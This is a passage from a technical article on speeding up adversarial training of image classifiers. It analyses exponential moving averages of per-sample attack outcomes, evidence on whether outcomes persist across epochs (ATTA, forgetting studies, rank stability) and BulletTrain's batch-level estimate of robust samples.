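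$$V=\beta^2V+(1-\beta)^2p(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,p(1-p)$$

With β = 0.9, the score has one nineteenth the variance of a single outcome, so it is as steady as a plain average of 19 outcomes. With β = 0.5, it has one third the variance of a single outcome.

Now suppose that p rises or falls by the same amount every epoch. The average age of the outcomes in the score, weighted as above, is β/(1−β) epochs, so just after an update the score equals, on average, the value p had that many epochs earlier. The code reads the score one epoch later, at the sample's next visit, so the total lag is β/(1−β) + 1 = 1/(1−β) epochs. If p falls by 3 percentage points per epoch and β = 0.9, the lag is 10 epochs and the code reads a score that is on average 30 points too high.

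The half-life, the number of epochs after which an outcome's weight has halved, is log 0.5/log β.

| β | Half-life (epochs) | Variance factor (1−β)/(1+β) | Standard deviation for p = 0.5 | Lag under a steady trend (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.053 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 100 |

The product of the variance factor and the lag is 1/(1+β), which always lies between 0.5 and 1, so no setting of β can make both small. When β is near 1, halving the variance doubles the lag.

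The noise matters most when separating borderline samples from those that the attack always breaks. With β = 0.5, the score of a borderline sample (p = 0.5) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so in one epoch out of ten it exceeds 0.9 and the sample looks like one that the attack always breaks. With β = 0.9, a borderline sample's average score is more than four standard deviations below 1, so the two kinds are rarely confused.

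With β = 0.99, the half-life is 69 epochs, which is too long for a run of 40 to 80 epochs. The starting value still has 67% of the weight after 40 epochs and 45% after 80. If scores start at 0.5, a sample that the attack broke in all of the first 40 epochs would score only 0.67, while one that it never broke would score 0.33. Bias correction would spread the scores out again, but they would then be close to plain averages over the whole run. After 80 epochs, the first outcome would count 45% as much as the latest one, although it came from a model that had barely begun to learn.

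### The best setting for a drifting sample

β should be as close to 1 as possible if vulnerability never changes, and low if it follows a strong trend. More realistically, vulnerability might drift up and down unpredictably. *Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighted Forecasts*, a 1960 paper by the economist John Muth, solved this case. According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, Milton Friedman had used an exponentially weighted average as a rule for forming expectations, and Muth looked for the kind of process that would make the rule optimal, which turned out to be a random walk observed with noise.

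For attack outcomes, the model has two equations. The sample's true vulnerability v changes by a random amount η each epoch, and an attack measures it with a random error ε:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+\eta_{t+1},\qquad y_t=v_t+\varepsilon_t$$

All the random terms are independent with mean zero. Only the ratio of the drift variance to the noise variance, q = Var(η)/Var(ε), matters.

The best β follows from the same kind of argument as the variance above. Let e be the sample's vulnerability at the next visit minus the stored score. Putting the two equations into the update shows that one epoch later this error is

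$$e' = \beta e+\eta-(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon$$

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. If M is the long-run expected squared error in units of the noise variance, then M = β²M + q + (1−β)², and therefore

$$M=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}+\frac{q}{1-\beta^2}$$

The first term is the noise in the score, as before. The second is the penalty for delay, which grows without limit as β approaches 1. Setting the derivative of M to zero gives (1−β)² + q(1−β) − q = 0, and the positive solution is

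$$1-\beta=\frac{-q+\sqrt{q^2+4q}}{2}$$

QuantEcon derives Muth's result using the Kalman filter, a general method for combining a prediction with a new measurement. The filter eventually gives each new measurement a weight of 1−β.

For q = 0.01, the square root of 0.0401 is 0.200. Subtracting 0.01 and halving gives 1−β = 0.095, so the best β is 0.905. For q = 1, the square root of 5 is 2.236, which gives 1−β = 0.618 and a best β of 0.382. The formula for M also shows how much a wrong setting costs:

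| q | Best β | Error M at the best β | M at β = 0.5 | M at β = 0.9 | M at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.905 | 0.105 | 0.347 | 0.105 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.382 | 1.62 | 1.67 | 5.32 | 50.3 |

A fresh attack measures the current vulnerability with an error of 1 in these units. At q = 0.01, the stored score is a far better estimate than one fresh outcome because it combines many measurements of something that has hardly changed. At q = 1, the stored score is worse, even with the best β. The two are equally accurate at q = 0.5, where the best β is also 0.5.

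For a borderline sample, whose success-or-failure outcomes have a noise variance of 0.25, a ratio of 0.01 means that its chance of breaking typically moves by 5 percentage points per epoch. A ratio of 1 would mean 50 points per epoch, which could not continue for long. High ratios are more plausible for continuous outcomes such as the adversarial loss, which Mądry and colleagues found to vary little between attacks on the same weights. With less noise to average away, β should be lower. However, any change that reverses by the next epoch also counts as noise, including the effects of fluctuations in the weights and of the random crops and flips that training code commonly applies to images.

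Muth also showed that the best forecast for the next period is the best forecast for every later period. The code can therefore leave a sample's score unchanged if it skips that sample for several epochs. But the expected squared error grows by q with each skipped epoch, so at q = 0.01 it would roughly double after ten epochs.

Binary outcomes violate the model in two ways. The random walk can take the vulnerability, which is a probability, outside the range from 0 to 1. The noise variance p(1−p) also depends on the vulnerability. For a sample with p = 0.95, it is 0.0475 rather than the 0.25 of a borderline sample, so a drift of 5 points per epoch gives q = 0.053 and a best β of about 0.80. A single β therefore can't be optimal for every sample. If all samples drift equally fast, the β derived for borderline samples makes the average adapt too slowly for the rest.

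Sudden changes are a more serious problem. In the model, changes are spread evenly over the epochs, but in practice many samples might become robust at once, for example when the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) drops on schedule. A β of 0.9 suits the epochs before the drop, when few samples change, but after the drop it leaves scores on the wrong side of 0.5 for up to seven epochs. The code could lower β for a few epochs after a scheduled drop, but this would not help with unexpected changes.

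### Estimating the parameter from recorded outcomes

The ratio q is unknown in practice, but recorded outcomes contain information about it. In *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, Pollock takes the differences between successive observations of a noisy random walk. Each difference is one step of drift plus the new noise minus the old noise, so its variance is the drift variance plus twice the noise variance. If the observations are m epochs apart, the drift part of the variance is m times as large and the noise part is unchanged.

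For success-or-failure outcomes, the average squared difference is the share of samples whose outcome has changed. Suppose 20% of samples have a different outcome after one epoch and 22% after eleven. The extra ten epochs added 0.02, so the drift variance is 0.002 per epoch. The noise variance is (0.20 − 0.002)/2 = 0.099, which gives q = 0.02 and a best β of 0.87.

This calculation assumes that the mixture of easy, borderline and hard samples stays about the same. While borderline samples are settling permanently on one side, the noise shrinks as the drift accumulates, and the calculation underestimates q.

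The experimenter can also choose β more directly, without the random-walk model. They record every outcome in one run of full adversarial training, compute the scores afterwards for several values of β, and keep the value whose scores best predict each sample's next outcome. For CIFAR-10 over 100 epochs, the record contains five million zeros and ones, which take very little time to process. It can also show whether early and late training need different settings. However, the recorded run must attack every sample in every epoch, so the method is worthwhile only if several similar runs follow.

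### Measured effects in ordinary training

The experiments that isolate the effect of averaging involve training without attacks and use ordinary losses or the model's uncertainty. Attack outcomes may drift faster or be noisier than these measures.

Evolved Sampling, the method of Cheng and colleagues, computes the current loss ℓ of every sample in a batch, draws a quarter of the batch by default, and runs the backward pass only on those samples. It uses two smoothing parameters, one for the weight w that determines the chance of being drawn and one for the stored score:

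$$w=\beta_1 s+(1-\beta_1)\,\ell,\qquad s\leftarrow\beta_2 s+(1-\beta_2)\,\ell$$

The code computes w from the old value of s. All scores start at 1/n, where n is the number of training samples. This is practically zero, and the method doesn't apply a bias correction. Instead, it trains on all samples in the first 5% of epochs, partly to get better starting weights.

With the defaults β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.9, the current loss makes up 80% of w and the stored average 20%. Cheng and colleagues show that this equals the updated average plus a multiple of its latest change, so a sample with a rising loss gets more weight than the average alone would give it. Under a steady trend, this reduces the lag behind the current loss from 9 epochs to 2. But w keeps 64% of the variance of independent noise, so it is hardly smoother than the loss itself. A plain average with β = 2/3 would have the same lag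 and keep only 20% of the variance. If the two-parameter version selects better samples, some of the rapid variation in the loss must be useful information.

Cheng and colleagues report that it does select better samples. They compared it with sampling by current loss alone, which corresponds to β₁ = β₂ = 0:

| Task | No selection | Current loss only | Evolved Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
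| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical), ALBERT language model | 56.7 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet-1K, fine-tuning a large vision transformer | 84.4 | 84.3 | 84.7 |

The full method also trains on all samples at the beginning and end of the run, so smoothing may not account for the whole gain. A plain average, with β₁ = β₂, helped less than the version with unequal parameters. Cheng and colleagues chose the defaults by a grid search on small tasks, where they were roughly the best. They used the same values in larger experiments, including the ImageNet run, which lasted only ten epochs. With β₂ = 0.9, the half-life was two thirds of that run. Such a long half-life probably did little harm because the current loss dominated the weight.

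An adversarial version of this method would not reduce the number of attacks, because its weights require the current adversarial loss. The variant with pruning is closer to using a record of past attacks. At the start of each epoch, it drops 20% of the samples using only stored weights, then selects within batches as before. Its default β₂ is lower, at 0.8. On CIFAR-10, it cut training time by 24% and reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 95.4% without selection. On CoLA, it scored 54.7, compared with 53.9 for random pruning. This 0.8 difference is weak evidence that it beats random pruning, because the score without selection varied more than that, from 55.0 in this comparison to 56.7 in the main one.

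Raju and colleagues tested averaging against no averaging more directly. They trained on CIFAR-10 and chose a new subset of the data every ten epochs, using the model's uncertainty about each sample. Averaging made no visible difference when they removed less than half the data. When they removed more, accuracy fell sharply if they used only the latest uncertainty, but it remained reasonable with the averaged score, even with 80% of the data removed.

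However, the averaged score may do no better than chance. *EMP* (2024), which proposes a competing method of data pruning, tested two of Raju and colleagues' selection rules against a new random subset each time. The rules performed about as well as random selection at moderate pruning rates and worse at high ones. Averaging may therefore have prevented the damage from noisy scores but failed to identify the most useful samples. Any test of averaged attack outcomes should include the same random baseline.

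## Whether attack outcomes persist from one iteration to the next

A running average of attack outcomes is useful only if a sample's past outcomes help predict its next one. Several research groups have measured how much carries over between epochs, but few measured the outcome of a new attack on the same sample.

### Four kinds of persistence

| What stays the same | Example | Support for a per-sample average |
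|---|---|---|
| The effect of an old perturbation | A perturbation that fooled the model on one image in epoch 20 also fools it in epoch 21 | Indirect, because the average stores outcomes and not perturbations |
| The outcome of a fresh attack | New attacks on the image succeed in both epochs | Direct |
| The rank order of samples | The image is among the most vulnerable tenth in both epochs | Direct, if the score only has to rank samples |
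| Average robust accuracy | Attacks break about half of all images in both epochs | None, because different images may break each time |

One of these claims can hold without the others. If every sample becomes more robust at the same pace, many attack outcomes change but the rank order doesn't. Average robust accuracy can also stay the same while samples trade places in that order. BulletTrain's running average over batches relies only on the average staying steady, so its success is not evidence that individual outcomes persist.

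If a sample's perturbation from the last epoch still fools the model, the sample is still vulnerable, and a new attack of similar strength will probably succeed too. But an old perturbation that has stopped working doesn't show that the sample is robust, because a new attack may find another one that works.

### Old perturbations against later weights

Transferability is the degree to which adversarial examples made for one model also fool another. Zheng and colleagues were the first to measure it between epochs of the same adversarial training run. For both CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), they took an adversarially trained model T and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the three epochs before it. They made adversarial examples against each checkpoint and tested them on T. For comparison, they did the same with three models trained in the same way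 from other random seeds.

Zheng and colleagues divided the number of examples that T misclassifies by the number that the source model misclassifies, and did the same with the loss. (Their paper defines both ratios with the numerator and denominator swapped, but a high value would then mean poor transfer.) Both ratios were above 0.93 for all three checkpoints, and higher than for the models from other seeds. The checkpoints therefore have more in common with T than just the data and training method. However, the test covers only one target model per data set, so it doesn't show how transferability changes during training.

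Zheng and colleagues then spread a single attack over several epochs. The attack took a few steps against an old checkpoint, then continued from the resulting perturbation against each later checkpoint, up to the current model. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs produced the same loss as 12 ordinary PGD steps against the current model. On MNIST, one step per epoch over 40 epochs matched 35 ordinary steps. A step against old weights was therefore about as effective as a step against current ones, provided the steps were the same size.

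Their training method, ATTA (Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples), is based on this result. It starts the attack on each sample from the perturbation it stored in the previous epoch. On CIFAR-10, it gave these results:

| Training method | Attack steps per epoch | Training time (minutes) | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
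| Ordinary PGD | 1 | 435 | 22.3% | 21.63% |
| Ordinary PGD | 10 | 2,027 | 47.07% | 46.77% |
| ATTA | 1 | 134 | 50.96% | 48.18% |
| ATTA | 3 | 267 | 52.56% | 50.77% |
| ATTA | 10 | 690 | 54.33% | 52.6% |

With one step per epoch, ATTA took a fifteenth as long as ten-step PGD training, but not all of this saving comes from reusing perturbations. Ten-step ATTA runs as many attack steps per epoch as ordinary ten-step training but finished in about a third of the time, probably because Zheng and colleagues trained it for only 40 epochs. Cutting the steps from ten to one accounts for the remaining factor of five. One-step ATTA's lead over ten-step PGD training shrinks from 3.9 percentage points to 1.4 when the test attack has 100 steps.

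The comparison between the two one-step methods is better evidence that old perturbations keep their strength. On CIFAR-10, ATTA more than doubled the robust accuracy of ordinary one-step training. The difference was larger on MNIST, where reusing perturbations raised the robust accuracy of one-step training from 15.82% to 96.31%. Forty-step PGD training reached 96.21%, but took 13 times as long as one-step ATTA.

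Reuse works much less well if the image has moved. The training code for CIFAR-10 shifts and flips images at random, so the last epoch's perturbation no longer lines up with the image. When Zheng and colleagues reused perturbations without correcting for this, one-step ATTA reached only 42.55% robust accuracy, compared with 50.96% for the full method. The full method reverses each shift and flip before it stores the perturbation, then transforms the image and the perturbation together in the next epoch. Training without random shifts and flips reached only 41.64%.

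A stored score is a single number, so it can't become misaligned in this way, but the random shifts and flips still add noise to it.

Persistence also seems to depend on what the attack maximizes. The usual attack in TRADES widens the gap between the model's clean and attacked predictions, both of which change during training. When Zheng and colleagues instead maximized the loss on the correct label, which stays fixed, the robust accuracy of one-step ATTA with TRADES rose from 52.08% to 54.50%. They attribute the gain to better transfer between epochs. If they are right, a stored adversarial loss may remain valid longer than a stored prediction gap, but their experiment doesn't test this.

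On CIFAR-10, ATTA also replaces all stored perturbations with small random ones every ten epochs. Zheng and colleagues explain that the weights change drastically early in training, which makes perturbations from that period useless later. On MNIST, they never reset the perturbations in 60 epochs of training. They don't report a CIFAR-10 run without resets, so it is unclear how much the resets contribute.

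### What a ratio of totals leaves open

The transferability ratios compare totals, and totals can match even if the individual outcomes are unrelated. As an invented example, suppose that an attack breaks 95% of 10,000 samples in each of two epochs. If the outcomes in the two epochs are independent, the expected numbers are:

| | Broken in epoch 21 | Not broken in epoch 21 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
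| Broken in epoch 20 | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Not broken in epoch 20 | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The ratio of the totals is exactly 1, and the outcomes agree for 9,050 samples, or 90.5%. Yet a sample's outcome in epoch 20 does not help predict its outcome in epoch 21, because the attack breaks 95% of the samples in each row. If the same 500 samples had withstood both attacks, agreement would be 100% and the totals would not change.

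A correlation distinguishes the two cases. Let a be the share of samples that break in both epochs, and let p and p′ be the shares that break in the earlier and the later epoch. The correlation is then

$$\varphi=\frac{a-pp'}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,p'(1-p')}}$$

For the table above, a and pp′ are both 0.9025, so φ = 0. If the same samples break both times, a is 0.95 and φ = 1.

Outcomes agree less often by chance when the attack succeeds less often. Adversarially trained models withstand roughly half of all attacks on CIFAR-10 test images, and at that rate independent outcomes would agree only 50% of the time. But the ratio of totals is then even less informative. If an old checkpoint misclassifies 50% of the samples and the current model 46.5%, the ratio is 0.93 even if the two sets of misclassified samples don't overlap at all. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the sets probably overlap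 a lot because both models classified the same altered images, but the ratio doesn't measure how much.

### Failed attacks that succeed later

Wang and Ding (2025), in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, instead collected adversarial examples that the model classified correctly at the time and tested whether the final model still did so. They compared adversarial training to continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and often loses the ability to do earlier ones. Because each epoch's adversarial examples depend on the current weights, they regarded successive parts of a training run as a series of slightly different tasks.

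They divided each run into five equal stages and made one collection of correctly classified examples per stage. Accuracy on each collection was therefore 100% at the start. With the usual limit on the change to any pixel, the final model's accuracy was:

| Data set | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.36% | 91.43% | 89.21% | 90.65% | 90.21% |
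| CIFAR-100 | 77.74% | 87.87% | 88.33% | 89.25% | 89.35% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 88.61% | 92.52% | 92.45% | 92.91% | 90.18% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58.98% | 81.53% | 80.70% | 81.05% | 75.83% |

In one case, the model classified an altered image of a ship correctly in the first three stages and wrongly in the last two. The probability of the correct class was 41.79% in the second stage and 7.15% in the fifth.

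These results don't contradict ATTA. Zheng and colleagues tested whether examples that fooled one model also fooled another up to three epochs later, while Wang and Ding tested whether examples that had failed to fool the model would fool it at the end of training, after a gap that could span most of the run.

After the first stage, the age of the examples makes little difference. On CIFAR-10, the final model misclassified 9% of the examples from the second stage and 10% of those from the last. A steady drift in the model's behavior should cause more errors on the older examples, so many of the errors may instead come from borderline examples whose predictions keep changing. A running average smooths out such fluctuations.

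The first stage differs from later ones, at least on the harder data sets. The final model misclassified 41% of the first-stage examples on Tiny-ImageNet and 22% on CIFAR-100, compared with 10–13% for later stages on CIFAR-100. This fits the observation that early perturbations soon become useless. The true difference may be larger, because a model that has learned little probably classifies only the easier examples correctly.

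It is harder to infer how often outcomes would change under fresh attacks. Wang and Ding generated the stored examples against earlier weights, so a fresh attack on the final model would probably succeed on more of the same samples. Their table also omits the examples that the model originally got wrong, which are needed as a baseline. If the final model classified 90% of those correctly too, the earlier outcome would have no predictive value.

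In a second experiment, Wang and Ding found much more forgetting. They stored the adversarial examples from the end of each stage and trained a new model on one set after another, each time until it converged. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first set fell from 93.30% to 42.24%. But the model trained on each fixed set of perturbations long enough to adapt to it, and never trained on the earlier sets again. Ordinary adversarial training generates new perturbations every epoch, so it probably causes less forgetting than this experiment suggests.

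The amount of forgetting also depends on the training method. Wang and Ding penalize predictions that differ from those of earlier checkpoints, with more weight on checkpoints that give the correct class a high probability. They report that this penalty reduces forgetting, and it raised the robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 49.11% to 51.22% under AutoAttack. Old scores would presumably stay valid for longer in a model trained this way.

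### Do samples keep their rank?

The evidence on rank order is more relevant to a per-sample average. Liu and colleagues averaged each sample's adversarial loss over all epochs of a run and ranked the samples by this average. They define the difficulty d(x) as the share of samples with a higher average loss than x, counting ties as half, so d(x) is close to 0 for the hardest samples and close to 1 for the easiest.

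To compare two training settings, Liu and colleagues averaged the absolute difference between each sample's two values of d. The result is 0 for identical rankings and 1/3 on average for unrelated ones, although they give 0.375 for unrelated rankings. It was 0.019 between repeated runs of the same 18-layer network, 0.023 between runs of 100 and 200 epochs, and 0.036 between the 100-epoch runs and those of a wide 34-layer network. The average sample would thus move by only two to four percentile points.

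These numbers may be too low for adversarial training. Liu and colleagues describe them as results for PGD, but a second set of comparisons gives 0.0857 for repeated PGD runs and 0.0189 for repeated runs on unaltered images. The first set also gives 0.0189 for repeated runs of the 18-layer network, so it may come from training without attacks. A movement of nearly nine percentile points is therefore the safer estimate, which is still only about a quarter of what unrelated rankings would give.

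Rankings changed much more with the type of attack. The difference between PGD training and training with FGSM, a single-step attack, was 0.168, about half the difference expected between unrelated rankings. Liu and colleagues changed both the attack and the resulting model, so the attack alone may have a smaller effect. Still, the result suggests a problem for any scheme that varies the number of steps per sample, because such a scheme would have to compare outcomes from weak and strong attacks.

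Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, used a measure that is even closer to an average of attack outcomes. Their "learning stability" is the share of epochs in which the model classifies a sample correctly under attack:

$$\text{stability}(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f_t(x+\delta_t)=y\right]$$

Here $f_t$ is the model at epoch t, $\delta_t$ is the perturbation, and the bracketed term is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the stability from 1 gives the plain average of the success-or-failure outcomes over all T epochs.

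Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of samples by stability was consistent across random seeds, training lengths, network types and three methods of adversarial training. The stability values, however, varied greatly with the length of training, because a model that trains for long enough fits almost every sample. Attacking every sample with a score above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, may therefore select very different numbers of samples in different runs, whereas attacking the top 30% would not.

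They also ranked samples by the clean probability of the correct class, by the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and by the first epoch in which the model withstood the attack. These rankings agreed less well across settings than the ranking by stability. The clean probability and the smallest perturbation came from a single checkpoint per run, so part of the stability ranking's advantage probably comes from averaging over many epochs.

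Averaging outcomes over one run still gives only a coarse ranking. A run of 160 epochs allows 161 values of stability, so if the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 were spread evenly, about 310 would share each value. Dong and colleagues averaged the ranks from ten runs to separate the images better. Liu and colleagues measured difficulty by average loss because loss is continuous, but found that average error gave nearly the same result, with a correlation of about 0.95. Success-or-failure outcomes therefore lose little information if there are enough of them to average.

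Neither study shows whether samples keep their rank from one epoch to the next, because an average over the whole run hides any changes within it. For example, in a run of 160 epochs, the attack could break one sample in each of the first 80 epochs and never again, and break another in every second epoch. Both samples would have a stability of 0.5, but the first sample's outcome would match the previous epoch's in 158 of 159 cases, while the second sample's never would.

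Attack outcomes appear to change systematically within a run. Liu and colleagues divided the training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked the average loss of several groups. The loss of the easiest group fell quickly early in training, while that of the harder groups fell mainly late in training. An average that includes many early outcomes will therefore overestimate how vulnerable the hard samples are late in training, even if it ranks them correctly. Lee and colleagues similarly found that a model can eventually withstand attacks on nearly all of the hardest training images.

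The ranking may also be less stable early in training. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) compared networks trained on handwritten digits for 1, 10 and 30 epochs and found that the easiest digits to attack differed between them. But this result is about whole classes rather than individual samples, and the networks were at least nine epochs apart.

Stable rankings are also an argument against a running average. If the order is nearly the same in every run, an experimenter could compute it once and reuse it, as EasyCore does with gradient norms from a reference model. A running average can improve on a fixed ranking only if it captures changes during the run or differences between runs.

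### How to measure persistence directly

The most direct evidence would be the correlation between the outcomes of fresh attacks on the same samples in neighboring epochs. A limited literature search found no published measurement of this correlation. One run of full adversarial training would provide the data, in the same record of outcomes that helps to choose β. The experimenter could then calculate φ from a two-by-two table of outcomes for each pair of neighboring epochs. Calculating it separately for the early epochs and for those just after a drop in the learning rate would show when old outcomes are least reliable.

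An experimenter could find out why outcomes change by running additional attacks on a small group of samples. With the weights fixed, the experimenter could attack the same version of an image again from a new random start, and then attack a newly shifted or flipped version. Any further disagreement between epochs would come from the change in the weights. Running both attacks on 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images every tenth epoch would add only 2% to the attack computation.

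The experimenter should also calculate φ for longer gaps, such as 5, 10 and 20 epochs, because a high correlation between neighboring epochs does not show that a running average is better than a fixed ranking from an earlier run. Suppose that 40% of samples always break, 40% never break, and the remaining 20% break half the time at random. Outcomes in neighboring epochs then agree for 90% of the samples, and φ is 0.8. φ would also be 0.8 after 20 epochs, because each sample's chance of breaking stays the same. A running average would work well here, since the borderline samples would have scores near 0.5, but a ranking from an earlier run would work just as well if the same samples were borderline in both runs. If φ falls as the gap grows, the samples' chances of breaking are changing during the run, and recent outcomes contain information that a fixed ranking lacks.

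## BulletTrain's running average over batches

BulletTrain's running average covers whole batches, so it estimates only how many samples in the next batch will withstand an attack. BulletTrain uses the current model's predictions on the unaltered inputs to identify which samples those probably are.

### Outlier, boundary and robust samples

Hua and colleagues divide the training samples into three groups according to the current model's predictions:

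| Group | Prediction on the unaltered input | Prediction on the attacked input | Number of attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Wrong | Not considered | $N_O$ |
| Boundary | Correct | Wrong | $N_B$ |
| Robust | Correct | Correct | $N_R$ |

A sample can change groups during training. An outlier becomes a boundary sample once the model learns to classify it, and a robust sample can become vulnerable again when the model improves on other samples.

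Hua and colleagues expected boundary samples to contribute most to robustness. The model already misclassifies outliers, so an attack only makes them harder to classify, while robust samples are far enough from the decision boundary to withstand it. They tested this on MNIST with a four-layer network, giving one group at a time no attack steps and trying between zero and seven steps for each of the other two. They ran a ten-step attack on each batch to identify the groups exactly.

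With seven steps for every sample, the network reached 90.6% robust accuracy. When boundary samples got no steps, no setting exceeded 40%. The best setting without steps for robust samples reached 89.2%, and the best without steps for outliers was about one percentage point above the 90.6% baseline. The last three results are each the best of many combinations, while the baseline is a single setting. This makes the low accuracy without steps for boundary samples more convincing, but the small gain from skipping steps for outliers could be chance.

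### How the algorithm assigns attack steps

Identifying the groups exactly takes a full attack on every sample, so BulletTrain estimates them from the forward pass on the clean (unaltered) inputs. This adds almost no computation to TRADES or MART, two variants of adversarial training whose losses cover both clean and attacked inputs, because they already need that pass. Plain adversarial training doesn't, so BulletTrain has to add it.

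The score for each sample is the signed prediction variance. For C classes it is

$$\mathrm{SVar}(x)=\pm\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(p_j(x)-\frac{1}{C}\right)^2$$

with a plus sign if the model classifies x correctly and a minus sign if it doesn't. The variance is zero when all classes are equally likely and grows as the model becomes more confident. With ten classes, a correct prediction with probability 0.9 scores 0.071 if the other classes share the rest equally.

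The variance is an imperfect measure of distance from the boundary. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on each of two samples. On the first, one wrong class has probability 0.4 and the other eight share the remaining 0.1, so the variance is 0.031. On the second, all nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.5 equally, so the variance is 0.018. The variance therefore ranks the first sample as safer, even though its probabilistic margin, the gap between the correct class and the most likely wrong one, is smaller. However, Hua and colleagues found that the cross-entropy loss and the gradient norm worked about as well as the variance, so the exact choice of score may not matter much.

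In their measurements, outliers mostly had the lowest scores and robust samples the highest, but the scores of boundary and robust samples overlapped. No fixed threshold separates these two groups, so the algorithm instead estimates the share of robust samples, $F_R$, and takes that share from the top of the ranking. After attacking each batch, it updates the estimate:

$$F_R \leftarrow p\,F_R+(1-p)\,\gamma\,a$$

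Here a is the share of the batch that the model classifies correctly after the attack, and the momentum p has the same role as β in the per-sample average. The caution factor γ, at most 1, lowers the estimate to allow for errors in the ranking.

For the next batch, the code computes the signed prediction variance of every sample and labels those with a negative score as outliers. It then labels the highest-scoring fraction $F_R$ of the whole batch as robust and the rest as boundary samples. Boundary samples get the full number of attack steps, robust samples get a few or none, and outliers get none. Finally, the code updates the model's weights on the whole batch, including the unaltered inputs.

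$F_R$ starts at zero, so at first the code treats nearly every correctly classified sample as a boundary sample and attacks it in full. Zero is the cautious choice because an estimate that is too low wastes computation, whereas one that is too high leaves vulnerable samples with a weak attack or none. With constant robust accuracy and p = 0.99, $F_R$ would still reach 98% of its final value within the 391 batches of the first CIFAR-10 epoch.

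### Why Hua and colleagues do not store sample histories

Earlier methods for ordinary training stored each sample's loss and used it to decide which samples to train on. Hua and colleagues argue that the model changes after every iteration, so the stored loss may be out of date for a sample the model has not seen recently. BulletTrain avoids this by computing a new score for every sample before it assigns any attack steps.

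They don't test this objection by comparing the two kinds of score. The objection is also weaker when adversarial training visits every sample once per epoch, because no record is then older than two epochs. A current score computed from the unaltered input may miss a vulnerability that the previous epoch's attack found. The overlap between boundary and robust samples shows that such errors occur, but not whether stored outcomes would produce fewer.

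Hua and colleagues also report no test of the momentum p, but a calculation suggests that its value hardly matters. With a robust accuracy of 60%, the share of correct predictions in a random batch of 128 has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. Even without averaging (p = 0), a deviation of that size changes the robust group by only about four samples when γ = 0.8. With p = 0.9, the running average has a standard deviation of one point and lags by only ten batches. The smoothing parameter matters much more for a per-sample average, which receives far fewer outcomes.

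### A worked batch

In a hypothetical run, robust accuracy is steady at 0.60 and γ = 0.8, so $F_R$ settles at 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 for any value of p. In one batch of 128 samples, the model misclassifies 23 of the unaltered inputs, which are the outliers. The 61 samples with the highest scores count as robust (0.48 × 128 = 61.4), and the remaining 44 are boundary samples.

The attack takes ten steps for each boundary sample, two for each robust sample and none for outliers, for a total of 440 + 122 + 0 = 562 steps, compared with 1,280 in full training. The average is 4.39 steps per sample, or 5.39 passes including the weight update, compared with 11 passes in full training. This reduces computation by a factor of 2.04. If robust samples also got no steps, the factor would be 2.48.

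The caution factor accounts for part of the remaining computation. About 77 samples would really withstand the attack, so only 28 are true boundary samples. Even with a perfect ranking, 16 of the 44 samples in the boundary group would not need the full attack. With γ = 1 and a perfect ranking, the reduction would be 2.5-fold.

### Whether weak attacks inflate the estimate

The algorithm measures robust accuracy on the same inputs it has just attacked with different numbers of steps. A sample in the robust group counts as robust if the model classifies it correctly after two steps, even if the model would misclassify it after ten. This raises $F_R$ and moves more samples into the group with the weaker attack. Outliers don't contribute to this problem because the model misclassifies them even without an attack.

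Hua and colleagues don't analyze this feedback, but the update rule makes it possible to estimate its size. Let ρ be the robust accuracy under a full attack, and let e be the share of the robust group that a full attack would break but the weak one doesn't. The measured robust accuracy is then $\rho+eF_R$, and the estimate settles where

$$F_R=\gamma\,(\rho+eF_R)\quad\Rightarrow\quad F_R=\frac{\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma e}$$

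For the batch above, an error rate of 10% raises $F_R$ from 0.48 to 0.52 and the robust group from 61 samples to 67. An error rate of 20% raises $F_R$ to 0.57 and the group to 73 samples. These figures are probably too low for a given starting error, because a larger group includes less confident predictions, so e would rise along with $F_R$.

The caution factor also limits how much the feedback can enlarge the robust group. Measured robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy when outliers get no attack, so $F_R$ can't settle above γ times the clean accuracy. With γ = 0.8, at least a fifth of the correctly classified samples, or 21 in this batch, keep the full attack. If γ were 1 and robust samples got no attack steps, the robust group could grow until it contained every correctly classified sample. The code would then make no attacks, and the average could not reveal the mistake.

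The published group sizes are consistent with some inflation. When Hua and colleagues gave robust samples no attack steps in TRADES, the robust group averaged 55% of the data, compared with 54% when they gave them two steps, even though the first model was 4.3 percentage points less robust on test images. An unbiased estimate should have been about three points lower for the first model than for the second. The comparison is rough because the group sizes are averages over training and the accuracies come from finished models. If inflation is a problem, the code could run the full attack on a few randomly chosen members of the robust group and use the results to correct the estimate. Using four per batch would add 32 steps to the 562, or about 6%.

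### Results in the original paper

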